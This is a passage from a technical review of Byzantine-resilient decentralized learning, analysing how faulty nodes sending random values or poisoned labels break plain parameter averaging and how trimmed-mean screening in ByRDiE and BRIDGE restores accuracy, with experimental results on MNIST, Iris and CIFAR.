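Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* how an attacker can shift a distant node's parameters by a chosen vector. Each node on the way divides a neighbour's message by its number of neighbours plus one, so the attacker multiplies its disturbance by all these numbers in advance. On the ten-node ring, the factor is 3 per hop. To add a vector x to the parameters of a node four hops away, B adds 81x to its own message in one round. This shifts the parameters of B's neighbours by 27x in the first round and those of the target by exactly x after four rounds.

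The calculation is exact because every node takes its gradient at the parameters it held before the disturbance arrived. Guo and colleagues assumed a single shortest path from the attacker to the target. With several, the disturbances would add up, and the attacker could use a smaller factor.

The two attacks differ mainly in what the sender knows. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and every vector the others propose, and may work together. A random broadcaster knows none of this. In one round it can shift a neighbour's parameters only by β times the distance between its message and the average of the other messages. In the ten-node network, this moves each parameter a tenth of the way from that average towards a random number between 0 and 1. The broadcaster can choose where the honest nodes end up only by choosing the interval it draws from,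 and it can't hold them still there.

Random values are enough to make plain averaging fail, for two reasons. The first is that repeated averaging gradually removes the honest nodes' starting parameters, so the sender doesn't need to know them and subtract them. Each round multiplies what is left of them by 1 − β. After 44 rounds with β = 0.1, less than 1% remains. The gradients keep adding new information, but the shrinking step size makes each addition smaller.

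Plain averaging also fails because ruining a model takes much less precision than choosing one. A sender needs a particular U to teach the network one particular wrong thing, but can use almost any point unrelated to the data to keep it from learning anything. A ten-class classifier whose weights are unrelated to the images will be right about one time in ten, and there are far more such weight vectors than good ones.

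Choosing better fixed weights is therefore not an effective defence. Giving a suspect neighbour a lower weight slows the drift and forces a knowledgeable attacker to send larger messages, but if the weight is not zero, the random values still eventually dominate, and the attacker can still dictate the result. To do better, a node has to make each message's weight depend on the values in it, as the trimmed mean does by discarding the highest and lowest values received.

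## What did the experiments with random broadcasts find?

Waheed Bajwa's group at Rutgers University ran the main tests of this fault, from ByRDiE in 2017 to the published version of BRIDGE in 2022. Plain averaging repeatedly failed when faulty nodes broadcast random values. Its accuracy on ten-class tasks fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, while methods that screened incoming values usually stayed close to the accuracy of a network without faulty nodes.

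### ByRDiE: two digits and three species of iris

In their main test of ByRDiE, which updates the model one coordinate at a time, Yang and Bajwa trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, which tend to be the hardest pair of digits to separate. They simulated 50 nodes and linked each pair with probability 0.5. Ten randomly chosen nodes broadcast values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each honest node had between 10 and 30 images, half 5s and half 8s. They averaged ten trials, each with a new network, new faulty nodes and a new split of the images, and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images of each digit.

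Nodes that trained alone did poorly because they had few images. DGD had access to far more data through the network but failed because of the faulty nodes. ByRDiE did better than both. Yang and Bajwa show these results as curves, without final percentages.

In this test, the drift of DGD's weights towards 1/2, the mean of the random values, should reduce accuracy to exactly 50%. The classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight, adds the results, and answers one digit if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Pixel brightness in MNIST runs from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.13, so if every weight has drifted to 1/2, the sum for a typical image is about 784 × 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 51. The jitter in the weights changes this by only about 0.3, so every image gets the same answer, which is correct for half of a test set with equal numbers of each digit. The shift to 1/2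 would therefore ruin this model by itself, whereas in a ten-class linear classifier it cancels out and the jitter causes the errors.

Yang and Bajwa also varied T, the number of times the nodes exchange and update one coordinate before moving on to the next. In a network of 50 nodes, 5 of them faulty, with 60 images per honest node, T = 1 gave the fastest early learning but the largest differences between the honest nodes' models, and T = 4 gave the slowest learning and the closest agreement. In a network of 20 nodes with only ten images each, accuracy and agreement both got worse as the number of faulty nodes rose from one to four. With five or more, ByRDiE often could not run, because it needs at least 2b + 1 neighbours per node to tolerate b faulty ones in the worst case. That is 11 neighbours for b = 5, and the average node in that network has 9.5.

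The Iris test used a much smaller problem, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. Yang and Bajwa trained a neural network with three hidden units, which has 27 parameters if each unit has a bias term. They used ten nodes, one of them faulty, and gave each honest node 15 flowers. They ran 200 trials from different starting points.

| Method | Average outer iterations to reach 95% accuracy | Consensus |
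|---|---|---|
| DGD | never reached | no |
| ByRDiE | 19 | yes |
| Coordinate descent on pooled data | 17 | not applicable |

ByRDiE needed about 12% more outer iterations, each of which updates every parameter once, than training with all the data in one place. DGD never reached 95% accuracy, but the table doesn't show whether it fell to the chance level of one third or just missed the target. One of the three species is easy to separate from the others, so a classifier could do much better than chance and still fall short of 95%.

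### BRIDGE in 2019: from 89.8% to 10.3%

For the tests in the first version of BRIDGE, Yang and Bajwa divided the 60,000 MNIST training images equally among 100 nodes (600 each) and linked each pair of nodes with probability 0.5. Ten randomly chosen nodes broadcast random vectors in every round. The model combined ten linear classifiers, each trained to distinguish one digit from the rest.

The other test used a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Ten nodes took part, one of them faulty, and each had 500 images. The faulty node drew its values from the distribution used to initialise each layer. The nodes updated their models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The results are averages over 100 trials.

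| Method | Linear classifier, 10 of 100 nodes faulty | Convolutional network, 1 of 10 nodes faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no faults | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Each node trains alone | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| Plain averaging with faults | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| ByRDiE with faults | 89.2% | not run |
| BRIDGE with faults | 89.3% | 95.8% |

Plain averaging lost almost 80 percentage points in the first test and 86 in the second. A node would have done much better by ignoring its neighbours.

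Cooperating gave a fairly modest benefit of 5.5 points for the linear classifier and 3.9 for the convolutional network. BRIDGE kept about nine tenths of that benefit in both cases. Screening probably doesn't account for all of the loss, because the faulty nodes' own images were also missing from training. In the linear test, 54,000 of the 60,000 images remained.

Yang and Bajwa point out that a single faulty node sending messages of ordinary size was enough to make the convolutional network fail. They write that in training with a server, a visible effect usually requires a sizeable share of faulty nodes or extremely large values, such as gradients with elements 100 times too big. This fits the update rule, in which the step size scales down gradients but not parameters.

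### Why 10% means that nothing is left

A classifier that has learned nothing about ten classes is right about one time in ten, even if it picks some classes much more often than others. If its weights are random and drawn the same way for every digit, each digit is equally likely to get the highest score for a given image, so the classifier is right with probability 1/10. The average accuracy over many such classifiers is 10%, although a single one may do somewhat better or worse.

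A classifier that gives the same answer for every image also has an accuracy near 10%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images but not exactly 1,000 of each digit, so always answering 5 is right for 892 of them (8.9%), and always answering 1 is right for 1,135 (11.4%).

To motivate their work, Yang and Bajwa report 9.8% accuracy for DGD on MNIST with one faulty node out of 100, in a set of slides titled *Adversarial-resilient Machine Learning for the Internet-of-Things*. The test set contains 980 zeros, so a classifier that always answers 0 scores exactly 9.8%. This could be a coincidence, but many programs return the first class when all ten scores are tied or are not valid numbers, so the run could also have broken down numerically. The slide doesn't specify what the faulty node sent. It also lists 10% for D-ADMM on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In D-ADMM, each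 node solves a small optimisation problem every round. For that result, 10 of 100 nodes were faulty, and the attack is again unspecified.

Chance-level accuracy therefore shows that the model is useless but not how it became so. Finding out how requires comparing the designs with the drift's predicted effects.

### Do the results look like drift?

On a complete graph with equal weights, the share of faulty nodes determines how fast the honest nodes lose their starting parameters. Most of the test networks were only half connected, but the average honest node still gave faulty neighbours about the same share of its weight as it would on a complete graph.

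| Test of DGD | Faulty nodes | Faulty weight | Rounds to halve the starting point's influence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 and 8, ByRDiE | 10 of 50 | 20% | 3.1 | fails |
| Iris, ByRDiE | 1 of 10 | 10% | 6.6 | never reaches 95% |
| Linear classifier, BRIDGE 2019 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 6.6 | 10.3% |
| Convolutional network, BRIDGE 2019 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 6.6 | 10.3% |
| Digits 5 and 8, Rutgers slides | 20 of 800 | 2.5% | 27 | fails |
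| Linear classifier, survey | 2 of 20 | 10% | 6.6 | fails |
| Linear classifier, BRIDGE 2022 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 17 | fails |
| Linear classifier, BRIDGE 2022 | 4 of 50 | 8% | 8.3 | fails, with lower accuracy |

The starting parameters should fade within a few dozen rounds in all of these tests. How far the accuracy then falls depends on the step size. If the random values for the 2019 linear classifier came from [0, 1], the jitter in each weight would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, which would move each digit's score by about 0.2 for a typical image. In a well-trained model of this kind, the right digit scores near 1 and the others near −1, a gap of 2. If the honest nodes keep 9% of that model, the gap is 0.18 and the accuracy would be around 30%. If they keep 1%, the gap is 0.02 and the accuracy would be 11% or 12%. These figures are rough, but the measured accuracy of 10.3% fits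 a run that continued until its steps were very small compared with the weight given to the faulty nodes.

In the 2022 version, Fang and colleagues found that DGD failed with two faulty nodes and did even worse with four. Four could hardly have done worse if two had already reduced the model to chance accuracy, so the model seems to pass through a stage where it is damaged but retains some of what it learned. This is consistent with a gradual replacement of the trained parameters, in which doubling the weight on faulty nodes roughly halves the share of the good model that survives.

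Honest nodes also failed to agree in the 2019 tests and on Iris, as predicted for incomplete graphs, where nodes have different sets of faulty neighbours. If ten of 100 nodes broadcast uniform random values from [0, 1], and each node is connected to about half the others, two honest nodes would differ by about 0.013 in each parameter, however small the step size. Over 7,840 parameters, that is a Euclidean distance of about 1.1.

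In the convolutional network, initial weights usually have a mean of zero, so the faulty node pulls its neighbours towards zero instead of 1/2. With ten nodes, one of them faulty, the remaining random variation in the weights is about 0.23 times the spread of the starting distribution. The honest nodes therefore end up with something like an untrained network whose weights are a quarter of the usual size, and its predictions are no better than guesses. The faulty node's message was the least conspicuous in these tests, but it did as much damage as the others.

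None of this is direct confirmation. The simplest check would be to record the average weight of the honest nodes during training and see whether it moves towards the mean of the random values, but the group's papers instead report accuracy and whether the nodes agree.

### The 800-node network and the survey

The largest network, described in Yang and Bajwa's slides, had 800 nodes linked with probability 0.5. In each iteration, 20 of the nodes broadcast a random number. That is 2.5% of the network, the smallest faulty share in any test known to have used random values. The task was again to separate 5s from 8s, with 40,000 test images. Each node had 250 images of each digit, which would make 400,000 in total, but the slides list 200,000 for the comparison run on pooled data, so one of the figures must be wrong. Yang and Bajwa conclude that DGD failed and that ByRDiE was more accurate than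 training on local data alone.

The survey by Yang and colleagues tested more defences on a smaller network. In its MNIST test, two of the 20 nodes sent values between −1 and 0, and the results were averaged over ten trials. DGD's accuracy collapsed, while the screened methods stayed about as accurate as they were without faults. Krum, which keeps only the vector closest to its nearest fellow vectors, was the least effective of the screened methods.

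Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes, four of which were faulty and alternated between sending near-zero values and values from (0, 20). They chose this pattern mainly to test defences for training with a server, then ran BRIDGE on the same task without one and found it competitive with the server methods. Plain averaging is very unlikely to withstand such messages. On a complete graph, an honest parameter would keep 80% of its value in each round and gain 2 in every second round, so it would end up swinging between about 4.4 and 5.6, while weights in such a network are normally well below 1.

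The group also released its code for the MNIST test, and the documentation, *Byzantine resilient distributed learning* (Shenouda, Yang and Bajwa, 2020), gives details that change how to read the results. All the methods used Adam, so the "DGD" in the plots is plain averaging with Adam steps, not the textbook algorithm. The code gives each node 2,000 images, as in the survey, but Shenouda and colleagues write that reproducing the published plots requires 100 per node. They had also lost the original code for Krum and another rule, Bulyan, so the new runs of those two match the old ones only in their general conclusions.

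According to the documentation, one trial of BRIDGE took about 100 seconds and one trial of ByRDiE took about three days, roughly 2,600 times as long. In a similar comparison in the 2022 version of BRIDGE, ByRDiE needed thousands of times longer to reach its final accuracy with two faulty nodes. This is why the group dropped ByRDiE from tests on larger models.

### The 2022 version: more faults and uneven data

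For the published version of BRIDGE, Fang and colleagues used 50 nodes, mostly with a link probability of 0.5. They compared four screening methods: the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, Krum and Bulyan. They first tested with no faulty nodes, but set every defence to guard against one. DGD reached 87.8% accuracy, the trimmed mean 87.6%, the median 87.3%, Krum 86.9% and Bulyan 83.1%. The trimmed mean therefore loses very little accuracy on this task when no nodes are faulty.

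With two and four faulty nodes, all four defences produced reasonably good models. Fang and colleagues then raised the number of faulty nodes to 6, 12, 18 and 24 out of 50, and tried networks with more links. The trimmed mean and the median performed very similarly wherever both could run, with Krum close behind. The median ran in every case, but the trimmed mean couldn't run with 18 or more faulty nodes at a link probability of 0.5, because nodes had too few neighbours left after trimming.

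On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier with the trimmed mean reached close to 39% accuracy, about the best such a simple model can do. A convolutional network did about as well with the trimmed mean or the median as it did when trained centrally. Krum got stuck at a poor solution with both two and four faulty nodes. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 92% to 95% accuracy without faults, and plain averaging failed with both two and four faulty nodes.

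All these tests gave every node a random sample of the images. Real devices hold different kinds of data, so Fang and colleagues also divided MNIST by digit. In the most extreme split, five nodes held all the 0s, another five all the 1s, and so on. BRIDGE with the trimmed mean was as accurate as it had been with random samples when zero or two nodes were faulty, but lost about 9 percentage points with four. A rival method by Peng and Ling lost about the same. When each node held two digits and each digit was spread over ten nodes, neither method lost a noticeable amount of accuracy.

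Fang and colleagues attribute the 9-point drop to a worst case in which all four faulty nodes hold the same digit, so that training misses 80% of its images. If the four nodes were picked at random, the chance of this was 50 in 230,300, or about 1 in 4,600. Unless the group placed them deliberately, something else must account for most of the loss. Trimming is a likely cause, since discarding the four highest and four lowest values can also discard those from the few honest nodes that have images of a particular digit. But trimming can't be the only cause if Peng and Ling's method, which was not BRIDGE, lost as much.

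### How far the results reach

Some of the most quoted results are reported without the range of the random values. Yang and Bajwa give [0, 1] for ByRDiE and the survey gives its intervals, but neither version of BRIDGE gives a range for its experiments with linear classifiers, in which faulty nodes broadcast random vectors. The code's documentation mentions only "random values".

The effect of the interval's position depends on the model. Ten-class linear classifiers often use the softmax loss, which depends only on the differences between the ten scores. Adding the same constant to every weight then changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, so under plain averaging [0, 1] and (−1, 0) would give the same accuracy. The interval's width still matters, because values from (0, 20) produce twenty times as much jitter as values from [0, 1]. For the classifier that separates 5s from 8s,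 the position is decisive. Values from (−1, 1) have a mean of zero and would leave only jitter, so the accuracy would vary around 50% instead of staying at exactly 50%.

The defences also had information that a real network would lack. In the 2022 tests, Fang and colleagues set b, the number of faulty nodes a screening rule tolerates, to the true number whenever there were faulty nodes. In the released code, one option sets b and another sets whether b nodes misbehave, so the actual number of faulty nodes is always zero or b. In the tests without faults, setting b one too high did little harm on MNIST, but these experiments don't show what happens when b is too small.

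The experiments used small models and old datasets. The classifier for 5s and 8s has 784 weights, the ten-digit version has 7,840, and the largest network whose size the group reports has 122,410. Iris dates from 1936, MNIST from the 1990s and CIFAR-10 from 2009. *The BRIDGE Framework* (Bajwa, 2024), presented in January 2024, still relied on the 50-node tests with MNIST and CIFAR-10.

With plain averaging, a model with billions of parameters should fail in the same way and at the same speed as a small one, because the drift acts on each parameter separately and its formula does not include the number of parameters. The effect of model size on screening is less certain. A trimmed mean lets through a random value that falls among the honest ones, and how often this happens depends on how widely the honest nodes' parameters are spread. Results on MNIST give little information about that spread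 in a large language model.

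## When does plain averaging survive faulty nodes?

Plain averaging survives a faulty node if the harm the node does in each round shrinks with the step size. This happens when nodes send gradients to a server instead of parameters to one another, or when a faulty node runs the algorithm correctly on bad data. Even against a random broadcast, averaging can work for a while if the faulty node's weight in the average is small compared with the step size.

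### Random values in place of gradients

Suppose ten nodes send gradients to a server, and one of them sends fresh uniform random numbers instead. The honest nodes again have quadratic losses with curvature λ, and w* is the minimum of their average loss. The faulty weight β is now the faulty node's share of the server's average, and the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − ρ(t) [(1 − β) λ (w(t) − w*) + β z(t)].

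Here, unlike in DGD, the step size also multiplies the random vector z(t), so it affects how fast the parameters move but not where they settle. Their expected values stop changing when the expression in brackets averages zero. At that point each parameter lies below its value in w* by

βm / ((1 − β)λ),

where m is the mean of the random values. For β = 0.1, m = 0.5 and λ = 1, the shift is about 0.056. Under DGD, the same sender would pull every parameter all the way to 0.5 as the step size shrinks.

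If m = 0, as with values drawn from (−1, 1), there is no shift. The noise remains, but shrinking the step size removes it. On the ten-node complete network, values from [0, 1] make each parameter fluctuate by about 0.002 even at a constant step of 0.01, compared with 0.066 under DGD.

The same contrast appears when a node sends nothing. In the server model of Blanchard and colleagues, the server treats a missing vector as zeros. When the vectors are gradients, this slows training by a fraction β but does not move the resting point. In DGD, a node that sends zeros in place of its parameters is a stubborn sender and pulls every other node's model towards zero.

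The shift is inversely proportional to λ, so in a direction where the loss curves a hundred times less, it is 5.6 instead of 0.056, well beyond the 0.5 that limits the drift in DGD. The extra loss at the resting point is (βm/(1 − β))²/(2λ) per parameter, so flat directions eventually add more loss than steep ones. Training rarely lasts long enough to reach that point. With a step size of 1/(10 + t), the push moves a parameter in a nearly flat direction by only about 0.23 in the first 990 rounds. In a ten-class softmax classifier, the constant part of the push does no harm because it shifts all ten scores equally.

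### Can one node ruin training with a server?

The shift formula lets us check Yang and Bajwa's claim that one node sending values of ordinary size can ruin DGD, while a server usually fails only when many nodes are faulty or the values sent are huge. The table assumes λ = 1.

| Faulty senders | Mean of the random values | Shift when a server averages gradients | Where DGD parameters drift |
|---|---|---|---|
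| 1 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 of 100 | 50 | 0.51 | 50 |

Faulty nodes can move the server's parameters by about 0.5 only if they make up half the senders, or if a single faulty node among a hundred senders sends values a hundred times larger. Yang and Bajwa describe something close to this, and attribute the difference to the consensus step, in which an honest node has to average in its neighbours' messages without being able to tell which neighbours are faulty.

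A vector of ordinary size for a set of parameters may be very long for a gradient. For a softmax classifier, the gradient on one image is at most twice as long as the image, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. A typical MNIST image, treated as a vector of 784 brightness values, has a length of about 9.4, so its gradient has a length of at most about 19. A random vector from [0, 1] has length 51. The server therefore withstands a message that is far too long to be a gradient, which strengthens the claim.

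The claim does not cover a sender that knows what the others are sending, since such a sender can dictate the server's average.

Experimenters who wanted noise to break a server therefore made it much larger, as with the Gaussian gradients in the 2017 conference paper by Blanchard and colleagues. Suppose one sender in ten draws each gradient entry from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 200, and λ = 1. At a constant step of 0.01, each parameter then fluctuates by about 1.5, compared with less than 0.01 if the standard deviation were 1. Reducing the step to 0.0001 cuts the fluctuation from 1.5 to 0.15. On a quadratic loss, huge noise with mean zero therefore delays convergence but does not prevent it. A neural network may not recover as easily, because a few jumps of that size early in training can move its weights into a region where the gradients are useless.

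### Faulty data on a healthy node

A node can follow the algorithm exactly and still be faulty because its data is bad. Blanchard and colleagues list a biased data distribution among the possible causes of Byzantine behaviour. Peng and colleagues study label poisoning, in which some nodes have false labels. In their example, a spam filter learns from users' reports, and a few users deliberately mark spam as legitimate. A poisoned node may have any fraction of its labels wrong, but it computes its gradients correctly from those labels and sends them on.

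Their analysis, which is for training with a server, uses two distances. The first, ξ, is the largest distance between any honest node's gradient and the average honest gradient, which measures how much the honest nodes' data differ. The second, A, is the largest distance between any poisoned node's gradient and the same average. A Byzantine node could make A arbitrarily large, but false labels can only increase it up to a limit. For a softmax classifier with K classes and non-negative inputs such as pixel brightness, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input vector among the nodes, however many labels are wrong.

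If a share β of the nodes is poisoned, the average of all the gradients differs from the honest average by β times the distance between the poisoned and the honest gradients, so by at most βA. Training settles where the overall average is zero, so the honest gradient there is at most βA long. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for noisy gradients with momentum and non-convex losses. The squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over training, ends up of order β²A². Their bound holds for any β below 1, even when most nodes are poisoned, but it then allows a large error.

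The same argument applies to the random gradients in the previous example, because their mean is also a fixed distance from the honest gradient and the step size scales them too. The limit on that distance and the scaling protect plain averaging, whether or not the sender is honest.

The errors of robust rules, which discard or limit suspicious messages, depend on ξ instead of A. If every node holds a different class, ξ and A are of the same order, so Peng and colleagues can compare the bounds directly. The error of plain averaging is then of order β²ξ². For the trimmed mean it is of order β²ξ²/(1 − 2β)², which grows without limit as the poisoned share β approaches one half.

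No rule can do much better than β²ξ² in this situation. To prove it, Peng and colleagues build two cases in which the server faces the same collection of local losses. In one case the unusual losses belong to poisoned nodes, and in the other some of them belong to honest nodes with unusual data. A rule with no information about which nodes are poisoned must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

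### How much better is the mean in practice?

Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten nodes, one of them poisoned. The poisoned node relabelled each digit b as 9 − b, either always or with some probability. They divided the digits among the nodes using a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controlled how even the split was. Small values gave each node only a few kinds of digit. They compared the mean with four robust rules. The three that appear below are the trimmed mean, FABA, which repeatedly drops the message farthest from the average, and LFighter, which groups the gradients into clusters and discards the suspicious ones.

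| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped at the poisoned node | Mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (fairly even) | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 (very uneven) | none | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 88.3% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The mean was the most accurate method in 21 of the 36 combinations tested, including all six with the most uneven data. In the third row, no labels were false, yet the trimmed mean was more than 14 points less accurate than the plain mean. Flipping every label lowered the mean's accuracy by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5. The mean's advantage on uneven data therefore comes mainly from keeping honest messages that the robust rules discard, and much less from resistance to the attack.

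The paper's title also overstates its results. When the poisoned node flipped all its labels, the mean won only at the most uneven setting, and with the parameter at 0.1 it finished 11 points behind the two best rules. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean only when the honest data are very uneven, or when the disturbance from the false labels is comparable to the differences between honest nodes.

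### Label poisoning without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) extends the same group's analysis to DGD. It assumes that the averaging weights are doubly stochastic and that a poisoned node averages its neighbours' parameters as the other nodes do. It again assumes that ξ and A bound the distances between gradients, and that no node's gradient changes too abruptly as the parameters change.

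Under these assumptions, the mean of all the nodes' parameters moves as it would in a healthy network, with the poisoned nodes' gradients counted in proportion to their number. The network as a whole therefore behaves like a server with the same senders. For a run of K rounds with a constant step of 1/√K, the lasting error is again of order δ²A², where δ is the poisoned share of the whole network. The honest nodes also reach consensus, with squared disagreement shrinking like 1/K. The graph affects how long consensus takes but does not affect the lasting error.

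The error of robust rules instead depends on the largest share of poisoned nodes in any honest node's neighbourhood, including the node itself. On one test graph, a fan with ten nodes, the poisoned node makes up 1/10 of the network but 1/3 of the worst-affected neighbourhood, so the squared shares differ by a factor of 11. On another, the two-castle graph, the shares are 1/10 and 1/9, and their squares differ by a factor of only 1.2.

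Honest nodes can also depend on the poisoned node to connect them. In the line graph that Peng and colleagues tested, removing the poisoned node splits the honest nodes into separate groups. If a rule rejects the poisoned node's messages, each group has to learn from its own classes alone. Under plain averaging, the poisoned node still passes on what it receives.

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten nodes, one of them poisoned, using a softmax classifier on MNIST and a larger image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100. When each node held its own classes, plain averaging was the most accurate method on the line and fan graphs and among the best on the two-castle graph. When every node held a random sample, the robust rules were as good or better. Results were similar for a still larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, where plain averaging trailed the robust rules on random and mildly uneven data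 and came second on very uneven data. All the attacks in these tests flipped labels, and the largest network had 30 nodes, so the evidence for large networks is mostly theoretical.

### Why the same average fails against a random broadcast

Both results concern plain averaging. A node with false labels affects the average differently from a node that sends noise because their messages are at different distances from the honest ones.

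On a complete graph with equal weights, all nodes start each round from the same average and then take their own gradient steps. A poisoned node's message therefore differs from the honest average by at most about ρA, where ρ is the step size and A is the maximum distance between two gradients. For the MNIST softmax classifier, gradients have length at most 19, so two of them are at most 38 apart, and at ρ = 0.01 the poisoned message is within about 0.4 of the honest average. A broadcast of uniform random values from [0, 1] is about 50 away from a small honest model, in every round and at any step size.

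The poisoned node also moves with the network. If it averages with nine honest nodes that share the optimum w*, and its loss has the same curvature as theirs but a minimum at v, the network settles around (9w* + v)/10. With w* = 0 and v = 1/2, that is a shift of 0.05. A broadcaster whose values average 1/2 ignores the other nodes' values, so the honest nodes eventually move all the way to 1/2.

A node that follows the algorithm can still do great harm if its loss function is unrestricted. In the earlier example from Sundaram and Gharesifard's argument, a third node with the invented loss (w − 30)²/2 brought the whole network to w = 10. Its gradient always differs from the average honest gradient by 30, and a third of 30 is 10, so the shift is the largest the bound allows. False labels are less dangerous because they cannot produce a gradient of arbitrary size.

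A faulty node can do harm even if it averages with the others. Suppose a hardware or software fault makes a node add 0.01 to every parameter after each correct DGD update. In the ten-node network, this raises the common mean by 0.001 per round, and only the gradients counteract it. The parameters settle 0.1 too high when ρλ = 0.01 and 1 too high when ρλ = 0.001. The second shift is worse than anything a [0, 1] broadcast could cause, although the error in each message seems negligible. Plain averaging tolerates a persistent error in the gradient because the step size scales it down, but a persistent error in the parameters accumulates.

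### Constant steps and rare faults

With a constant step on a complete graph, random broadcasts pull plain averaging only partway from w*, and the resting point has a weight of ρλ/(β + ρλ) on w*. Keeping that weight at 90% or more requires ρλ ≥ 9β, which allows at most one faulty node in 90 when ρλ = 0.1 and one in 900 when ρλ = 0.01. A constant step helps little in flat directions, where ρλ is much smaller, and it leaves the honest nodes in slight disagreement.

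With a constant step of 1/√K over K rounds, longer training affects the two faults differently. Under label poisoning, a longer run reduces disagreement between the honest nodes and brings the error closer to its fixed floor. With one random broadcaster among ten nodes and λ = 1, the weight on w* falls from 9% in a run of 10,000 rounds (step 0.01) to 1% in a run of a million rounds (step 0.001).

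A small faulty weight also delays the damage. With β = 0.001, averaging takes about 690 rounds to halve the influence of the starting parameters, compared with 6.6 rounds at β = 0.1. If the step size is 1/(10 + t) and λ = 1, the faulty node's pull matches that of the gradients only at about round 990. A test of a hundred rounds would therefore show little damage and could make plain averaging look safe.

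The experiments had far larger shares of faulty nodes than this. Even in the 800-node Rutgers test, where 2.5% of the nodes were faulty, keeping 90% of the weight on w* would have required ρλ of at least 0.225. Even at the largest usable step, ρλ is only about 1 in the steepest direction, so only directions with at least about a fifth of the steepest curvature could have met that condition.

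## How does screening stop random values, and what does it cost?

Plain averaging tolerates a fault whose harm shrinks with the step size, but the harm from a random broadcast doesn't shrink this way. With screening, each node discards extreme values before averaging. This limits the effect of a false message to roughly the differences between the node's honest neighbours, which shrink as the steps get smaller. However, screening requires more links in the network, discards some honest information, and can make training go badly when the nodes hold different kinds of data.

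### One coordinate, step by step

BRIDGE adds one operation to DGD. In each round, an honest node j with |N_j| neighbours does the following:

1. It broadcasts its parameter vector and receives its neighbours' vectors.
2. In each coordinate separately, it discards the b largest and the b smallest of the received values.
3. It averages the remaining |N_j| − 2b values together with its own value, which it never discards. The results for all coordinates form a vector y_j(t).
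4. It takes its gradient step from there: w_j(t+1) = y_j(t) − ρ(t) ∇f_j(w_j(t)).

With b = 0, this is DGD with equal weights. The node sorts each coordinate separately, so it may use a neighbour's value for one coordinate and discard the same neighbour's value for another.

Suppose a node holds 0.04 in some coordinate and has five neighbours. Four are honest and send 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, and the fifth sends a random 0.83. Plain averaging gives 1.03/6 ≈ 0.172, more than four times the honest mean of 0.04. With b = 1, the node discards 0.02 and 0.83 and averages 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and its own 0.04 to get 0.045.

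The size of the false value no longer matters. If the fifth neighbour had sent 0.07 or 20, the answer would still be 0.045. Fang and colleagues also point out that BRIDGE never permanently labels a node as malicious, so a node that recovers from a temporary fault counts again in the next round.

### The bias that remains

The average is 0.005 too high because the node discarded an honest 0.02 along with the random 0.83. Trimming removes values from both ends, but a value drawn uniformly from [0, 1] lands above all the honest values in this example 94% of the time, below them 2% of the time and among them 4% of the time. When honest weights lie near zero, the node therefore discards its lowest honest neighbour's value in nearly every round, which pushes the average up each time. Random values from (−1, 1) would land above and below the honest values about equally often, so the errors would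 mostly cancel.

Screening can push the average slightly in the same direction every round, but on a complete graph this push shrinks with the step size, unlike the drift that ruins plain averaging. Suppose one of ten nodes broadcasts random values, and the nine honest values in a coordinate follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Discarding the lowest honest value raises the average by about 0.18s. The honest nodes differ only by their latest gradient steps, so s is proportional to the step size. The push and the gradient steps therefore shrink together, and the gradients can counteract the push.

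With quadratic losses of equal curvature, the honest nodes settle about 0.18S away from w*, where S is the standard deviation of the values the nodes would choose on their own data. If S is 0.1, the error is about 0.018 at any small step size, whereas plain averaging would eventually move the same parameter to 0.5. If all the data come from one population, S falls as each node gets more examples.

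A lemma in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) bounds the error of a trimmed mean in terms of the honest values' random scatter and the systematic differences between nodes. The bound does not depend on the Byzantine values. For the six numbers above, it allows an error of up to 0.015, three times the actual error.

### Why a surviving value does no lasting harm

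Trimming may not remove every false value. In the example, if the random value were 0.055, the node would discard 0.02 and 0.06 and keep the false value. The proof that BRIDGE works relies on a simple observation about such cases.

A node has at most b Byzantine neighbours. If a value from one of them survives screening, the b largest values discarded cannot all be Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and the same is true of the b smallest. Every surviving Byzantine value therefore lies between two honest values and equals a weighted average of them.

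The false value 0.055 equals 0.125 × 0.02 + 0.875 × 0.06. The node's average of 0.03, 0.05, 0.055 and 0.04, which is 0.04375, is therefore also a weighted average of honest values only, with weights of 0.25 on each of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, about 0.03 on 0.02 and about 0.22 on 0.06.

Applying this to every node and coordinate removes the Byzantine nodes from the equation. For each coordinate,

W(t+1) = Y(t) W(t) − ρ(t) G(t),

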